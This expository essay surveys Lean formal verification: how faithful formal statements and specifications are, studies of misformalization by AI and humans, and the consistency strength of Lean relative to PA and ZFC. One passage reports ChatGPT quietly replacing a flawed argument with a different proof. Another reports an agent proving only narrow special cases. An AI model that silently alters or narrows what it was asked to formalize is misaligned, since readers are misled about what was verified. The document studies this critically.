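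The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully.

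He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and, in a consistent theory, impossible to prove. But this argument does not rule out a list that is too broad. A list with an extra entry, or with a condition loose enough to admit groups that do not belong, would still contain every finite simple group, and its completeness would still be provable.

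For much of current mathematics, even writing the formal statement is infeasible. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, rated the main theorems of 207 recent papers by how hard they would be to state in Lean. They formalized 50, none of them from the 74 papers in the two hardest categories. In the hardest category, defining the concepts would alone be a major research project. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes work towards formalizing the classification from published books and papers, notes another difficulty, which is that two sources can define the same object under different conventions. Each formalization may then be faithful to its own source, but a Lean proof cannot combine them until someone proves how the two definitions are related.

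In about 13% of the OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, by Buzzard's count, the formal statement was not even an attempt at the theorem that readers care about. It seems to him that OpenAI published before some formalizations were finished. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

### What can be proved about a specification

The same problem arises when the statement is a program specification. A proof assistant cannot check whether a specification matches what was intended, but it can check proofs of several useful facts about the specification. These facts matter more as AI models begin to write specifications as well as programs.

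Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers. Here are two specifications, each a relation between the input `xs` and the output `ys`:

```lean
def Weak (xs ys : List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def Full (xs ys : List ℕ) : Prop :=
  ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs

theorem empty_ok (xs : List ℕ) : Weak xs [] := by
  exact List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Weak` requires only that the output be in increasing order, with repeats allowed. The theorem `empty_ok` shows that the empty list is an acceptable output for every input, so a program that always returns it meets the specification. `Full` also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Nagashima's sorting example has the same two requirements.

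It is useful to prove that the specification can be met at all. For `Full`, we can write a simple sorting program and prove that its output always satisfies the specification. This catches requirements that are too strong. If `Full` used < instead of ≤, the input [3, 3] would have no acceptable output, because no arrangement of two equal numbers is strictly increasing. This check does not catch the mistake in `Weak`, because a correct sorting program satisfies `Weak` too.

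Many specifications also make assumptions about the input. If no input satisfies them all, every program meets the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found contradictory assumptions in a benchmark problem about repeating sequences. A period of a sequence is a distance after which it repeats, and the formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. But under the definition used, 0 is a period of every sequence, so the assumptions could never all hold, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them. A single example that satisfies all the assumptions is enough to prove that they are not contradictory.

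We can also prove that a specification excludes particular wrong outputs. For the input [3, 1, 3], `Full` rejects both [] and [1, 3], while `Weak` accepts both. The output [1, 3] would also expose a subtler mistake, a specification that requires the input and output to contain the same numbers but ignores repeats. Like ordinary software tests, these proofs cover only the errors someone thought of, but a single proof can cover infinitely many outputs, such as all those of the wrong length.

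Finally, we can compare two specifications. Any output that satisfies `Full` also satisfies `Weak`, but the reverse is false, as the empty list shows. If two people or two AI models write specifications independently, a proof that the specifications are equivalent is some evidence that neither writer made a slip, though both may have misunderstood the request in the same way. We can also prove that `Full` accepts exactly one output for each input, so any two programs that satisfy it return the same list.

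A simple program can serve as the second specification. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura described writing a three-line function that applies an operation to every entry of a tree-shaped data structure, then asking an AI model for an optimized version with a proof that it gives the same results. The model returned about 70 lines. A person can find out what those lines compute by reading the three-line version and relying on the equivalence theorem.

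His talk also described how an AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file recovers the original, for every file under one gibibyte and every compression level. This is what most users care about, but it does not imply that the compressed file is any smaller, since two functions that only copied their input would satisfy the same theorem.

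A proof that two statements are equivalent is less informative when both are theorems. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give the example of a translator that should write "there are infinitely many odd numbers" in Lean but writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Lean can prove that each statement implies the other, because it can prove either one without using the other as an assumption. The translation is still wrong, even though the proof of equivalence is valid. Specifications such as `Weak` and `Full` avoid this problem because they describe an arbitrary input and output, so they are equivalent only if they accept exactly the same pairs.

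Even a good specification describes a program only within a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. Nagashima reports that Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, under certain assumptions about execution and limits on input size. A function that does not crash may still return the wrong answer, and Anthropic listed the adequacy of the specifications and machine models among the limitations.

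### How often statements are wrong

Several groups have measured how often formal statements, mostly in mathematics, differ from what their authors meant. The figures are not directly comparable because the groups used different materials and defined errors differently.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined three projects in which AI agents had translated textbooks into Lean. A language model judged whether the Lean and textbook versions of each statement implied each other and, because of the problem with equivalent theorems, whether they were similar in meaning. It judged 54%, 73% and 82% of the statements in the three projects to be faithful. One of those figures is weak evidence, because for nearly all of that project's statements the model was given a description written by the AI system instead of the textbook's words. Two of the researchers rechecked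 20 of the model's verdicts on their own project and agreed with 18. In the other two, the model had rejected statements that they considered faithful.

The unfaithful statements often covered less than the textbook did, which a kernel does not check. For one textbook theorem about n × n matrices of any size, the agent instead proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7. Other statements added an assumption that was not in the textbook, or formalized only one part of a definition with several parts.

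Lean experts sharply criticized a larger attempt by Meta. In the spring of 2026, the company announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into a library of 45,000 Lean declarations. In its paper, Meta claimed success on 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, who examined that book's translation, wrote on the Lean community's forum that he could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

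Human experts make these mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing their 50 statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol to check for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the statements, which the group fixed before releasing the dataset. In October 2026, Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of misformalized ones. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts such errors by type, and only about 3% are misreadings of Lean's syntax. Other types include wrong quantifiers, missing hypotheses and conventions that the source never spelled out.

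Ammanamanchi and colleagues used software to look for flawed problems in 13 versions of five popular benchmarks for AI provers. It raised 4,833 warnings across 10,318 problems. Most flagged only suspicious patterns, such as a division with nothing to rule out a zero denominator, which matters because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. For 398 warnings, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. These totals do not give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions. The researchers also tested two AI provers on 20 flawed statements that were impossible to prove. The provers solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

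AI models can help find these errors, but how much they help varies. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems for six kinds of error, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The newer models that Browning and colleagues used found mistakes that careful experts had missed, and nobody has since found another in the 50 statements. The setting may explain part of this difference, since the newer models could read the full paper and test special cases in Lean.

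The same audit showed that comparing a formal statement with the printed theorem cannot always settle whether the translation is faithful. In 7 of the 50 papers, the published theorem was false as printed because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem gave an upper bound for a positive number in terms of the logarithm of another quantity, but did not exclude the case where that quantity is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Literal translations of these theorems would also have been false, so Browning and colleagues formalized what they thought the authors had meant, and asked the authors when it was unclear.

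### A different proof of the same theorem

Not every difference between a paper and its Lean code is an error. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 differences from research-level projects, each linking a line of Lean to a sentence in the source, and reports that word-for-word translation into Lean is often impossible. The implications of a difference depend on whether it affects the theorem's statement or only its proof.

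In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how a formal proof can differ from the argument it was meant to translate. Their example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model's Lean proof instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted this proof, which confirms the claim but not the original argument. Rewarding a model for getting code accepted encourages it to repair or replace a faulty argument without disclosing the change.

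Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a conventional paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a certain function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives. The extra derivative is needed because the Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, while the terms in the paper's sum shrink like 1/k³. The Lean bound on the effect of pressure also differs from the paper's in its form and method of proof.

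Neither case casts doubt on the final theorem. The Lean proof uses its own versions of the intermediate results, so it does not need the paper's stronger lemma. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description that accompanies the code, the final theorems cover fluid in all of space and fluid in a space that repeats periodically. In both settings, the theorems state that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution exists for all time (in the first setting, none with bounded energy). These theorems correspond to two of the alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. To check that the Lean code proves what OpenAI announced, a reader should compare the final statements with the official ones. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct,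 and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong.

The objection is that the Lean code does not verify the paper. This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the argument or use one of its lemmas elsewhere. Someone who cited the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives would rely on a result that no kernel had checked in that form. Because that reader is interested in the lemma itself, the difference between the two proofs becomes a difference between two statements.

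### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They argue that doing so is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

They imagine a textbook that refers to one polynomial p from a list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The book defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so neither N nor r exists.

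Lean accepts a translation anyway. The usual way to write "the smallest number in this set" is the function `sInf`, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and proves the identity for that r. Bastounis and colleagues regard this as a mistranslation because the code refers to a number that the book failed to define. In their view, a trustworthy translator must refuse in such cases, so it must be able to tell whether N exists.

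Deciding whether the equation has a solution for a single n is as hard as the halting problem. A program can search for a solution and stop if it finds one, and a theorem completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970 shows that equations of this kind can encode the halting of any program. Deciding whether N exists requires knowing whether the search runs forever for some n. Even a machine that could answer every halting question would have to try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would never finish if N did not exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for polynomials with at least nine variables besides n, no method can always give the right answer, even with a perfect solution to the halting problem. They obtain problems of this sort at every finite level of difficulty by defining N with longer chains of "for every" and "there is".

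The theorem applies to a translator that must produce, for every polynomial on an infinite list, either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. A translator that may leave a case undecided or ask the author does not have to solve the problem.

A translator also doesn't need to know whether N exists if it can write the assumption into the statement: "there is a smallest such n, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity". If N does not exist, this statement is false, and the prover will fail to prove it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell analysed phrases of the form "the so-and-so" in much this way in 1905. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author took N's existence for granted and did not assert it. But a reader would usually want a hidden assumption stated, and stating it leaves the hard mathematical question to the prover, as it should.

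The theorem implies very little about any particular translation. It does not prevent us from establishing that a given Lean statement matches a given sentence, just as Turing's result does not prevent us from proving that a given sorting program always halts. One line of algebra settles the matter in the example with x₁ + x₂ − n. The difficulty does not arise for Fermat's Last Theorem or Goldbach's conjecture, because neither refers to a number whose existence is in doubt. The stronger part of the paper is its practical warning that acceptance by Lean does not show that a translation is faithful, which would be true even if the hardness theorem were false.

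### Why stronger axioms do not close the gap

Moving to a more powerful theory would not expose a misstated theorem, because adding axioms never invalidates a proof. Karazoupis's proof with the primes 3 and 3 remains a proof in every extension of the original theory. A guarantee that the theory proves only true sentences would not help either, because his theorem is true, though it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

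The facts that expose such mistakes are usually elementary. The calculation 0³ + 0³ = 0³ shows that the first Fermat definition is wrong, and 3 + 3 ≠ 20 shows that the Goldbach pair fails. Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, proves both facts. The hard part is thinking to ask whether zero should count, or how subtraction behaves, which requires knowing what the statement was supposed to mean.

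A stronger theory can sometimes prove that two formal statements are equivalent when a weaker one cannot, which is useful if people already trust one of the statements. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland could mechanically match the proof's five main theorems against a separate challenge file. But both were formal code, so people still had to judge whether the challenge file expressed the hypothesis. Checking that file against a third formal statement would raise the same question about the third. At some point a person, perhaps with an AI model's help, has to read a formal statement and decide whether it expresses what they meant.

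## How strong the axioms of current proof assistants are

When a kernel accepts a proof, the checker's theory derives the formal statement. Even if that statement expresses what the reader meant, what they can conclude depends on the theory. An AI system that proves a fact about whole numbers in Lean can use principles about enormous infinite sets, and Lean's output may not show that it did. A reader who accepts only Peano arithmetic (PA), or only ZFC, may therefore get a checked proof that relies on axioms they do not accept.

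### Comparing theories

The simplest way to compare two theories is by the sentences they prove. If their languages differ, this requires a translation, such as the one that turns sentences about natural numbers into sentences about sets. It represents each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is the empty set and 2 is {0, 1}.

Logicians also compare theories by the consistency sentences they prove. If a theory S is consistent and contains arithmetic, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(S), the sentence about numbers that expresses S's consistency. Logicians say that a theory T that proves Con(S) has greater consistency strength than S.

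An interpretation of a theory S in a theory T is a translation of S's language into T's under which T proves the translation of every axiom of S. Any proof in S then becomes a proof in T. A contradiction in S would therefore become a contradiction in T, so S is consistent if T is.

Two theories can agree by one of these measures and differ by another. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. In the 1930s, Gödel interpreted ZFC in ZF by considering only sets that can be built up in a certain orderly way. His interpretation leaves the natural numbers unchanged, so ZF and ZFC prove the same sentences of arithmetic, and if either is consistent, both are. But if ZF is consistent, it does not prove the axiom of choice.

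### From Peano arithmetic to Lean

This table lists five theories from weakest to strongest. If the theories are consistent, the theory in each row cannot prove the theorem in the row below it.

| Theory | What its sentences can quantify over | A theorem it proves |
|---|---|---|
| PA | natural numbers | Con(Robinson arithmetic) |
| Second-order arithmetic | numbers and sets of numbers | Con(PA) |
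| Higher-order logic (HOL) | numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on through every finite level | Con(second-order arithmetic) |
| ZFC | all sets | Con(HOL) |
| Lean's theory, with its three standard axioms | types, arranged in an endless series of universes | Con(ZFC) |

The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to build a model of it. By the axioms of second-order arithmetic, every formula defines a set of numbers. From these axioms, one can prove that some set contains exactly the codes of the true sentences of PA's language. PA's axioms are all true, the rules of inference preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false, so PA does not derive 0 = 1. HOL allows quantification over sets of sets of numbers, which is enough to define truth for second-order arithmetic and prove its consistency in the same way.

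ZFC is stronger than HOL and can prove that HOL is consistent. The proof uses sets arranged in levels. V(0) is empty, and each finite level after it is the set of all subsets of the one before. V(ω) is the union of the finite levels and contains every natural number, V(ω + 1) is the set of all subsets of V(ω) and so contains every set of natural numbers, and the levels continue in the same way. ZFC's replacement axiom says that if a rule assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, then those objects also form a set. The rule that takes each natural number n to V(ω + n) therefore gives a set of levels, and their union is V(ω + ω). This set is large enough to hold every type that HOL can build from the truth values and the numbers, so HOL has a model and is consistent.

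Zermelo's older set theory, which lacks replacement, cannot prove that V(ω + ω) exists. HOL is weaker still. Roux (2015) notes in *Embedding Z (or other ZFC fragments) in HOL* that HOL has exactly the strength of Mac Lane set theory, a version of Zermelo's theory in which the formulas that define subsets may not quantify over all sets. Replacement also matters outside logic. Harvey Friedman showed in 1971 that Zermelo's theory cannot prove Borel determinacy, a statement about infinite two-player games, and Donald Martin proved it in ZFC in 1975.

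The name of a proof assistant does not always indicate how strong the axioms behind a proof are. Paulson (2025) points out in *Set theory with types* that a HOL user can add a type of sets and give it the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms. An auditor of an Isabelle/HOL proof should therefore check whether the project has done this.

Lean's theory is stronger than ZFC. It corresponds to ZFC with an infinite list of extra axioms, namely that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, that there are at least two, and so on. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set with fewer than κ members has fewer than κ subsets, and every union of fewer than κ such sets has fewer than κ members. V(κ) then satisfies every axiom of ZFC, so ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent.

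### Building sets out of types

Every object in Lean has a type, and types have types too, called universes. The number 3 has type `Nat`, `Nat` has type `Type 0` (or just `Type`), `Type 0` has type `Type 1`, and so on without end. No universe can contain itself, because that would lead to a contradiction. Propositions belong to a separate universe at the bottom, `Prop`. A type of functions defined on all of `Type 0` must belong to `Type 1` or higher, but a proposition about everything in `Type 0`, or in any other universe, still belongs to `Prop`. Logicians call `Prop` impredicative for this reason.

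In 1997, Werner, in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets*, showed how to model set theory in a type theory of this kind. He adapted an idea of the logician Peter Aczel, who represented a set as a tree with a branch for each member. In Lean, the definition is:

```lean
inductive PSet : Type 1 where
  | mk (A : Type) (f : A → PSet) : PSet
```

The tree `mk A f` stands for the set whose members are the trees `f a`, one for each object a of type A. If A has no objects, the set is empty. If A is `Bool`, which has two objects, the set has at most two members, and if A is `Nat`, we can get the set of natural numbers. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches some branch of the other. The set of all subsets of `mk A f` needs a branch for every way of selecting objects of type A, so we label its branches with the objects of type `A → Prop`. This type is small enough because `Prop`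 belongs to `Type`.

Replacement is harder to model. If every a is related to exactly one set y, building a tree whose branches are these sets requires a function that returns y when given a. But Lean does not generally let us extract data from a proof that something exists, because it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. Werner used a form of the axiom of choice to supply the function, and with excluded middle he could then model all of ZFC.

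Adding universes lets the type theory model inaccessible cardinals. Trees whose labels all come from a lower universe represent "small" sets, and these trees can all be branches of one larger tree. The larger tree represents a set closed under the operations of set theory, as V(κ) is when κ is inaccessible. Werner concluded that n + 2 universes are enough to model ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. He checked the main encoding in Rocq but left for later the formal proof that the large set yields an inaccessible cardinal.

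Universes alone do not provide this strength. Martin-Löf type theory, an ancestor of Lean's theory, also has an infinite sequence of universes, but it lacks an impredicative `Prop` and excluded middle. According to *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016), Martin-Löf's theory is only as strong as a tiny fragment of second-order arithmetic.

### Building types out of sets

Conversely, Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, uses ZFC to build a model of Lean's theory. The model represents each type as a set and each function type as the set of all functions between the corresponding sets. It represents a false proposition as the empty set and a true one as the set {•}, whose single member stands for all of the proposition's proofs. Werner had used the same idea for his own type theory. Each universe `Type n` becomes V(κ) for an inaccessible κ, because V(κ) is closed under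 the operations that build new types, as a universe must be.

If Lean's theory proved a contradiction, the proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which is impossible. Any one Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals is always enough to model it. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, cautions that the argument does not directly cover Lean 4, which added kernel features such as nested inductive types. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

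### Why Lean and set theory agree about numbers

These models show only that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if the corresponding set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino's stronger result, that the two theories prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, depends on how each model interprets the natural numbers.

Suppose the set theory proves such a sentence, φ. The proof is finite, so for some n it uses only ZFC and "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals". Werner's trees provide a model of these axioms inside Lean, so Lean proves that φ is true in the model. But in this model φ is about trees, whereas a Lean user who writes φ means it to be about the numbers of type `Nat`. The numbers in some models do not match `Nat`. For example, Lean can also build a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), in which some "number" encodes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, although Lean proves that no `Nat` does.

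Bresolin and Mamino prove that the numbers in Werner's model correspond to Lean's. They define, by recursion on n, when a tree represents the number n, and give a similar definition for sets of numbers. They show that this representation matches the objects of type `Nat` one-to-one with the model's numbers, preserves addition and multiplication, and matches every set of numbers in Lean with one in the model. They conclude, by induction on the structure of φ, that φ holds in the model exactly when it holds of `Nat`. They formalized this half of the argument in Lean.

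For the converse, suppose that Lean proves φ with a proof term e of type φ. Bresolin and Mamino first rewrite `Nat` as a type of trees, the form of data that Carneiro's model handles. With enough inaccessible cardinals for the universes that e uses, ZFC can then assign sets to φ and e, and prove that the set for e is a member of the set for φ. The set for φ is either empty or {•}, so having a member makes it {•}, which means φ is true in the model. The model's numbers are a copy of the usual ones, and its sets of numbers correspond to all the usual sets of numbers, so ZFC with those inaccessible cardinals proves φ itself.

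Second-order arithmetic can describe particular functions on the real numbers, but it cannot make statements about all of them. The agreement probably extends to those statements too. In a forum discussion begun by Rute (2025), *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, the logician James Hanson sketched an argument that it holds for statements about any structure that ZFC can define and prove unique, such as the real numbers. The argument covers theorems whose proofs use Lean's choice function, as long as their statements don't mention it.

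Bresolin and Mamino call their set theory ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". For their theorem to be correct, this phrase has to mean the list of axioms "there are at least n strongly inaccessible cardinals", one for each n. The single sentence "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" is stronger, because it lets us prove that ZFC plus the list is consistent. Let κ₀, κ₁, κ₂, ... be the inaccessible cardinals in increasing order. For every n, V(κₙ) is a model of ZFC that contains the n inaccessible cardinals below κₙ. A contradiction derived from ZFC plus the list would use only finitely many axioms. Those axioms are all true in one of these models, so the contradiction would be true there too, which is impossible.

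So ZFC with the single sentence proves that the list theory is consistent, which is a Π1 sentence that Lean cannot prove unless its own theory is inconsistent. If Lean could prove it, Lean could also prove its own consistency, because Carneiro's model shows that Lean's theory is consistent if the list theory is. This does not affect Bresolin and Mamino's argument, which uses only finitely many inaccessible cardinals for each φ.

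### What the axiom listing leaves out

`#print axioms` exposes missing proofs and unusual assumptions, but it does not measure logical strength, because much of Lean's strength comes from the kernel's rules for universes and inductive types. Boldt (2025) asked in *What can we prove* which facts about numbers Lean can establish, and Hanson pointed out that it proves Con(PA), the consistency of Peano arithmetic, "without any axioms".

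The proof can follow the pattern used for second-order arithmetic. The definition of `Nat` comes with an induction rule, so Lean needs no axiom for induction. We define, by recursion on formulas, what it means for a sentence of PA to be true of `Nat`, then show that PA's axioms are true, its rules preserve truth and 0 = 1 is false. PA uses excluded middle, but we can avoid assuming it in Lean by reading "there is an x" as "it is not the case that there is no x".

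Hanson observes that the line between axioms and rules is somewhat arbitrary. Someone could declare all the axioms of Peano arithmetic to be rules and say that it proves its theorems without axioms. In type theory, "axiom" means specifically an assumption with no built-in way to compute with it, and Lean's listing reports axioms in this sense.

Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives a more striking example. He proves in Lean that excluded middle implies the consistency of ZF, and so, by Gödel's result, of ZFC. The theorem's statement and Lean's report on it look like this, with the proof left out:

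```lean
theorem con_ZF (em : ∀ p : Prop, p ∨ ¬p) : Con ZF

#print axioms con_ZF
-- 'con_ZF' does not depend on any axioms
```

The listing does not include excluded middle because it appears as a hypothesis. In ordinary Lean proofs, excluded middle is a theorem that Lean's library derives from choice and the other two standard axioms. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes several such derivations in type theory, all of which need some extensionality assumption, such as that equivalent propositions are equal.

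### How excluded middle gives the consistency of ZF

Werner needed choice to obtain replacement, so it was natural to expect Lean's theory without choice to be much weaker than ZF. Carneiro gets around this by using accessibility, one of the few kinds of proposition from which Lean can extract data. Given a relation that places some objects below others, an object is accessible if everything below it is accessible, which rules out endless descents from it. Given a proof that x is accessible, Lean can define a function at x by recursion on the objects below it, and the function's values can be anything, including sets.

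Carneiro uses this recursion to turn a description of a set into the set itself. His example is a natural number n that we know only through a proposition. A chain of nodes stands for n, n − 1 and so on down to 0. At each node, the recursion adds one to the value of the next node, if there is one. It does not have to decide whether a next node exists, because for any proposition P and set t, Lean can form a set that equals t if P is true and is empty otherwise, by taking the union of copies of t, one for each proof of P. The value at the start of the chain is therefore n.

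The same method works for ordinals, which continue the natural numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, has no predecessor, so its node must combine the values of infinitely many others. For larger ordinals, there is no fixed bound on how many nodes the recursion needs. The recursion computes the value of one node below, uses this value to generate a large supply of labels, then tries a node for every label and keeps the results only from nodes that exist.

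Replacement follows if every ordinal has a suitable description. Suppose a rule assigns a set to each member x of a set s. Carneiro builds a tree whose root has a branch for each x, and that branch describes the ordinal of the level where the set assigned to x first appears. The recursion at the root returns an ordinal above all of these. The level of V at that ordinal contains all the assigned sets, and the separation axiom, which forms subsets, picks them out.

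The descriptions must follow a single rule, because selecting one for each x would require choice. For an ordinal η with no predecessor, other than 0 and ω, Carneiro considers every function that starts from a set in V(η), is definable by a formula about V(η), and takes values at arbitrarily high levels below η. He uses all of these functions together and never selects one. There are then two cases:

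- Every such η has at least one of these functions. The rule then describes every ordinal, replacement holds for the trees, and the trees are a model of ZF.
- Some η has none. Definable functions on sets in V(η) then never reach arbitrarily high levels, which is what replacement needs, and V(η) itself is a model of ZF.

By excluded middle, one of the cases holds, so ZF is consistent. The proof uses only `Prop` and two further universes. It is still an open question whether Lean can prove Con(ZF) without assuming excluded middle.

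Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code for this proof, about 2,000 lines, and proposed the main recursion and the rule for describing ordinals. Several earlier arguments from the work were wrong, and formalizing one pen-and-paper proof exposed a gap in it. Carneiro avoided Mathlib because its proofs use choice freely, which would have made the axiom listing uninformative.

### Reading an AI-generated proof

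Counting universe levels gives an upper bound on the strength of a Lean proof. In a discussion begun by Rute (2024), *Theory of Lean with n universes*, Carneiro suggests imagining a kernel that stops with an error if it meets a universe above level n. If this kernel accepts a proof, ZFC with about n inaccessible cardinals proves the same theorem. The count must include universes that arise while the kernel compares and simplifies expressions, so searching the proof's text is not enough.

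This bound is often far too high. In Lean, the definition of a group is a function that takes a type and returns a type. Its domain is all of `Type`, so even writing it down uses a higher universe. A set theorist would define a group with a formula, which needs no inaccessible cardinal. Hanson (2025), *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, started a discussion in which Buzzard recalls that a program Carneiro wrote for Lean 3 reported that a trivial fact about finite sets used `Type 4`. Adding even one inaccessible cardinal to ZFC gives a stronger theory, which proves Con(ZFC), then Con(ZFC + Con(ZFC)), and so on.

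The gap is large for Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard says that Andrew Wiles's proof and everything it relies on avoid inaccessible cardinals, and that the logician Colin McLarty has shown that much less than ZFC is enough. Many logicians suspect that PA is enough. But the kernel's acceptance of Anthropic's Lean proof establishes only that ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals derives the theorem. Showing that ZFC or PA derives it takes a further argument about the mathematics.

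A program could remove the inaccessible cardinals from some Lean proofs, but not all. Hanson notes that ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves Π1 sentences that ZFC does not. A theorem's logical form doesn't show whether the inaccessible cardinals can be removed from its proof, since Con(ZFC) and Fermat's Last Theorem are both Π1. Carneiro has proposed interpreting `Type` as a smaller set, closed under fewer operations than V(κ), and then checking that a given proof never needs the missing operations. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, he discussed what Lean's rules for inductive types imply for a tool that would automatically check whether a proof can be replayed in ZFC.

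For now, someone who accepts ZFC and also believes that ZFC with the list of inaccessible cardinals added is consistent can accept any Π1 theorem that Lean proves, but does not know whether ZFC alone proves it. Translating the Lean proof into another system may not settle this. Bresolin and Mamino say their theorem makes it possible in principle to translate Lean proofs about arithmetic automatically into Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant for set theory, but the translated proofs could still use inaccessible cardinals.

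Someone who accepts only PA can conclude less. PA can prove that a given Lean proof follows Lean's rules, since checking this is a finite calculation. For a Π1 theorem φ, PA can also prove that if Lean's theory is consistent, then φ is true. PA does not prove that consistency, so they must assume it.

To avoid the assumption, the reader can ask the AI system for a proof in PA itself and run it through a small checker such as Peano Lab's. Lean could help find one, because it can also express the statement "PA derives φ". A Lean proof of that statement might still rely on inaccessible cardinals, so the reader would want to see the PA proof itself.

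## What a fixed set of axioms cannot settle

Some true statements have no proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), so no AI system, however capable, can supply one to a reader who accepts only PA. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent theory a checker could implement leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as the theory contains basic arithmetic.

### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

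- A program can recognize T's axioms.
- T proves simple facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 ≠ 3, and that the only numbers below 3 are 0, 1 and 2. Robinson arithmetic is more than enough.
- T is 1-consistent, so if it proves that some number passes a mechanical test, some number does.

The theorem is that some sentence of arithmetic is undecided in T, meaning that T neither proves nor refutes it.

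The second theorem is that T does not prove Con(T), the usual arithmetical sentence for its consistency, though the logician Sergei Artemov disputes that this sentence captures what consistency means. The theorem requires only that T be consistent, not 1-consistent, but T must also have induction for Σ1 formulas. If T is also 1-consistent, it does not refute Con(T) either. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) proves both theorems in Lean under these hypotheses.

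The proofs need a sentence that refers to itself. For any formula θ(x), there is a sentence ψ such that T proves "ψ if and only if θ(ψ)", where the ψ in brackets stands for the sentence's code. To build ψ, let d(x) be the code of the sentence we get by putting the number x in place of the variable in the formula with code x. Computing d is mechanical, so T can express it. Let m be the code of the formula θ(d(x)), and let ψ be the sentence θ(d(m)). Putting m into θ(d(x)) gives ψ, so d(m) is the code of ψ by the definition of d.

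Gödel applied this to the formula "x is not provable in T", which gives a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". If T proved G, T could verify that proof by calculation and derive Prov(G), but it could also derive the negation of Prov(G) from G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. If T refuted G, it would prove Prov(G), and by 1-consistency there would be a proof of G, so T would be inconsistent. G is therefore undecided, and it is true, because it amounts to the claim that T does not prove it.

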